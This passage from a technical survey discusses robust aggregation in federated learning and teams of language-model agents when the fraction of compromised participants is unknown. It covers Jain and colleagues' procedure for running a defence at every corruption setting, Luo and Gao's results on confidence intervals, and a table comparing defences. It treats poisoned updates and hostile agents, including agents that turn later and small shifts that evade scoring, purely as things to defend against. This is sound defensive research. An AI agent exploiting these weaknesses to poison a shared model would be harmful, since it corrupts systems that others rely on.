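If the server had enough trusted data to train a good model alone, it wouldn't need the clients. Shestakov and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 trusted images alone and reached at most about 61% accuracy. Collecting a few samples from every client can reduce the mismatch. *FedGuard* (2025) describes an earlier method, DiverseFL, in which clients give up some privacy by uploading such samples to a protected part of the server. Teams of language models can use a judge in place of trusted data, as credibility scoring does, but they then depend on the judge.

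### Running a defence at every setting

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show how to remove the setting from an existing algorithm. The algorithm must come with a known error limit for each setting, which holds whenever the setting is at least the true level of corruption. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm at a range of settings.
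2. Around each result, mark the region that its error limit allows.
3. Start from the highest setting and work down for as long as all the regions so far share at least one point. Return any point that they share.

Suppose settings of 40%, 20% and 10% have error limits of 4, 2 and 1, and the algorithm returns 0, 1 and 5. The regions run from −4 to 4, from −1 to 3 and from 4 to 6. The first two overlap between −1 and 3, but the third lies outside that range, so the procedure stops at 20% and returns, say, 1.

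If the true level is 20%, the true and returned values are both within 2 of the result at 20%, so they are at most 4 apart. In general, the error is at most twice the limit the algorithm would have had if set to the true level. Jain and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor. A version that only compares pairs of results is easier to compute, but its factor is 3. For a continuous range of levels, they use settings spaced by a constant ratio, such as 1.1, which adds slightly to the error. A team of 20 has ten possible settings, from 0 to 9, so ten runs cover them all.

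The procedure gives a lower limit on the compromised fraction, but a trimmed mean needs an upper limit, so the level at which the procedure stops isn't a safe f̂. In the example, the procedure shows that the compromised fraction is above 10%, because otherwise the true value would lie in all three regions. It doesn't show that the fraction is at most 20%, since attackers who control 40% of the agents could have produced the same results.

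The conversion also requires knowing how much honest reports vary, because the error limits usually depend on it. Jain and colleagues prove that the conversion can fail if both the corruption level and the honest spread are unknown, because unusual reports could then be either attacks or honest variation. Chen and colleagues' κ is defined relative to the actual honest variance, whatever its value, so the conversion can't remove the harm from overestimating the corruption level in their setting.

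*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) extends the idea to learning whole distributions. Jain and colleagues left its use in gradient descent, the basis of federated learning, as an open question.

### Why the margin of error still needs the number

A result in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) seems to contradict this. Luo and Gao consider n reports, most of them normally distributed around an unknown value with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining fraction η of reports could be anything. They want an interval that contains the unknown value with, say, 95% probability.

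If η is known, the best interval has a length proportional to 1/√n + η. If the defender knows only that η is at most 5%, the best length is proportional to

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/η)).

This applies even if there are no attackers, when only the first term remains. If the defender knows that η is zero, halving the interval takes four times as many reports. If η is unknown, halving it takes n⁴ reports instead of n, so a defender with 100 reports would need 100 million.

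For some distributions, more data cannot shrink the interval below a certain width. Suppose honest reports follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Honest reports centred on 0 then have exactly the same distribution as a mixture of 95% honest reports centred on 0.05 and 5% hostile reports chosen to make up the difference. No amount of data can distinguish these cases, so a valid interval has to include both 0 and 0.05.

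The same example shows why the two results are compatible. The median of these reports is close to 0. It has almost no error if there are no attackers, and an error of about 0.05 if 5% of the reports are hostile, which is reasonable for that level of corruption. The median is therefore about as accurate as it can be in both cases, without knowing η. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' proof that an estimate can be nearly as good as if η were known. But the defender can't tell which case applies, so any valid margin of error has to allow for the worse one. This is why the example also fits Luo and Gao's proof that the defender can't determine how accurate the estimate is.

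*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds the same gap for proportions. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) assume that attackers can only shift the centre of their reports and have the same random noise as everyone else. Not knowing η still widens the interval. If the size of the noise is also unknown, its length can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving the interval takes at least 256 times as many reports.

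*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to reports with many components, such as model updates. Fast algorithms can estimate the average essentially as accurately without knowing η as with it. But when η is unknown, the region that should contain the true average is much larger and much harder to compute. For a broad class of algorithms, halving the region's width raises the required computation to roughly the fourth power.

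Early probes can supply the missing upper limit on η. Luo and Gao give a formula for the median's margin of error when such a limit is known. For 1,000 reports, the margin is about 0.24 honest standard deviations if the limit is 5%, and 0.14 if it is 1%. With 1,000 agents and error-free tests, about 56 clean results justify the 5% limit and about 240 justify the 1% limit, each with 95% confidence. The margin also fails up to 5% of the time, so the total risk is at most 10%. The probes are useful to a defender who has to state a margin of error before acting on the answer. A defender who only wants a good answer can use the median without them.

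| Defence | Needs f̂? | What it needs instead or as well | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean or Krum, set to an upper limit | Yes | Enough clean probes and a known miss rate | Lower accuracy if f̂ is too high, possible collapse if it is too low |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | No | An honest majority | An error of up to about one honest standard deviation, even without attackers |
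| Testing every agent, one by one or with PASAC | No | A reliable test that attackers can't recognise | Up to n probes or more, and no protection against agents that turn later |
| Bayesian aggregation (Karakulev and colleagues) | No | A statistical model of the updates | Depends on how well the model fits |
| Trusted-data scoring (ByGARS, BANT, Grad-BANT) | No | Representative trusted data and, for BANT, one honest client | Lasting error if the data don't match, and weakness against small shifts |
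| Running an algorithm at every setting (Jain and colleagues) | No | A known error limit for each setting, including the honest spread | Several runs and two to three times the error limit |
| Interval for an unknown level (Luo and Gao) | Only a loose upper limit | A known distribution of honest reports | A very wide interval, which may not shrink with more data |
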